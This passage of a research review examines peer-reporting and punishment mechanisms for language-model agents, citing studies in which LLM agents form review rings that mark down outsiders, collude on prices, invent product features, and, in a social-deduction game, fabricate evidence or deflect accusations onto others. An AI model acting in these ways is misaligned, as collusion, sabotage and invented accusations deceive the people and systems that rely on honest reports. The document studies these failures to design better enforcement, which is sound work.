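RepVote and EscRepVote add up the reputations of everyone who reports the same target, so several unreliable agents can start a check together. The judge still has to find a violation, which limits the damage. If the platform removed agents after enough reports, coordinated false reports would be far more dangerous.

Competing agents may need little encouragement to coordinate. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference where language-model agents reviewed their competitors' papers. Marking down a rival's paper can free a place, but the place goes to some other rejected paper, so a lone reviewer seldom benefits. A ring of five agents that shares its successes has five times as much to gain from each act of sabotage, at the same risk of an audit. DeepSeek agents in such rings marked down outsiders at 75% of opportunities, compared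 with 12% for agents outside rings.

The shared goal only partly explains why ring members mark down outsiders. Members still did so 39% of the time when Li and colleagues told them to count only their own papers. Agents running a Qwen model showed a smaller difference of the same kind. Someone designing a mechanism only to make false accusations unprofitable might therefore underestimate how often allied agents would make them.

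Severe punishment can make reports less reliable. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who fear retaliation and may have their own reasons to accuse someone. When the penalty is severe and a court convicts anyone who probably committed at least one of several alleged offences, witness reports can become uninformative and offences frequent. A lower penalty can then deter more offences and make the reports more informative. Judging each accusation separately avoids this even when the penalty is severe. Ye and Steinhardt used only permanent removal, so their results cannot show whether temporary suspension would have worked better.

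### Training under the mechanism

Like the language models that could fine one another, these agents did not update their weights during play. Training them under the simplest rule would make false reports more common, because agents that removed rivals this way would earn more.

Stricter rules could teach agents to stop reporting altogether. Under Backfire, an accuser risks removal even when its report is accurate. In the 32-agent marketing example, an accurate report is worthwhile to a selfish agent only if the judge will uphold it at least 97% of the time, and every other remaining agent shares the benefit without taking the risk. Agents trained on their own rewards would probably leave reporting to others, which is second-order free riding. If all reporting stopped, false accusations would end, but so would enforcement. EscRepVote carries less risk for accusers, but it doesn't reward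 accurate reports.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) proposes paying agents to monitor one another. Fees for using the system fund the payments, rather than fines, because an offender could avoid a fine by rejoining under a new identity. In the paper's model, these payments can make violations arbitrarily rare. If payment depended on a judge's verdict, however, agents would learn to file whatever reports the judge tends to uphold.

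Agents might also fail to discover useful punishment during training. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices against different rivals. One rival answered price cuts with its own. Models trained against it learned to keep prices high, but did not respond when a copy of themselves cut its price. Another rival kept undercutting unless the model started a costly price war. Starting one would have been profitable, but no model learned to do so unaided because the models almost never tried it. Each of nine trained models started a war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to undercutting. Agents would try reporting more often, since it requires a smaller sacrifice than a price war and the prompt mentions it. But a model that seldom reports anyone would have few chances to learn that it should.

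Training might make penalties more effective. In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, losing reputation hardly changed how often untrained merchants invented product features. The merchants became much more honest only when the program prompted them after each loss to reconsider what they had done. Training could teach agents to connect a penalty with the conduct that caused it, provided that they experienced the penalty for a false report. Ye and Steinhardt's reputation scores did not make that penalty visible.

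*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies language models trained together on both sides of a game in which four honest players try to identify a hidden impostor and vote to eject a suspect. Rewarding messages that moved others' suspicions towards the real impostor helped roughly double the honest players' win rate, compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only game results and tasks. The honest players also learned to invent evidence, because a convincing accusation won votes whether or not its details were true. Impostors learned to respond to accusations by accusing someone else, and players that had seen nothing sometimes believed them.

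In some early runs, the honest players learned to stay silent and eject whoever spoke. This worked almost perfectly while the impostor did not know the convention. The researchers prevented it by keeping one honest player from learning, so the others had to account for an innocent player who might speak.
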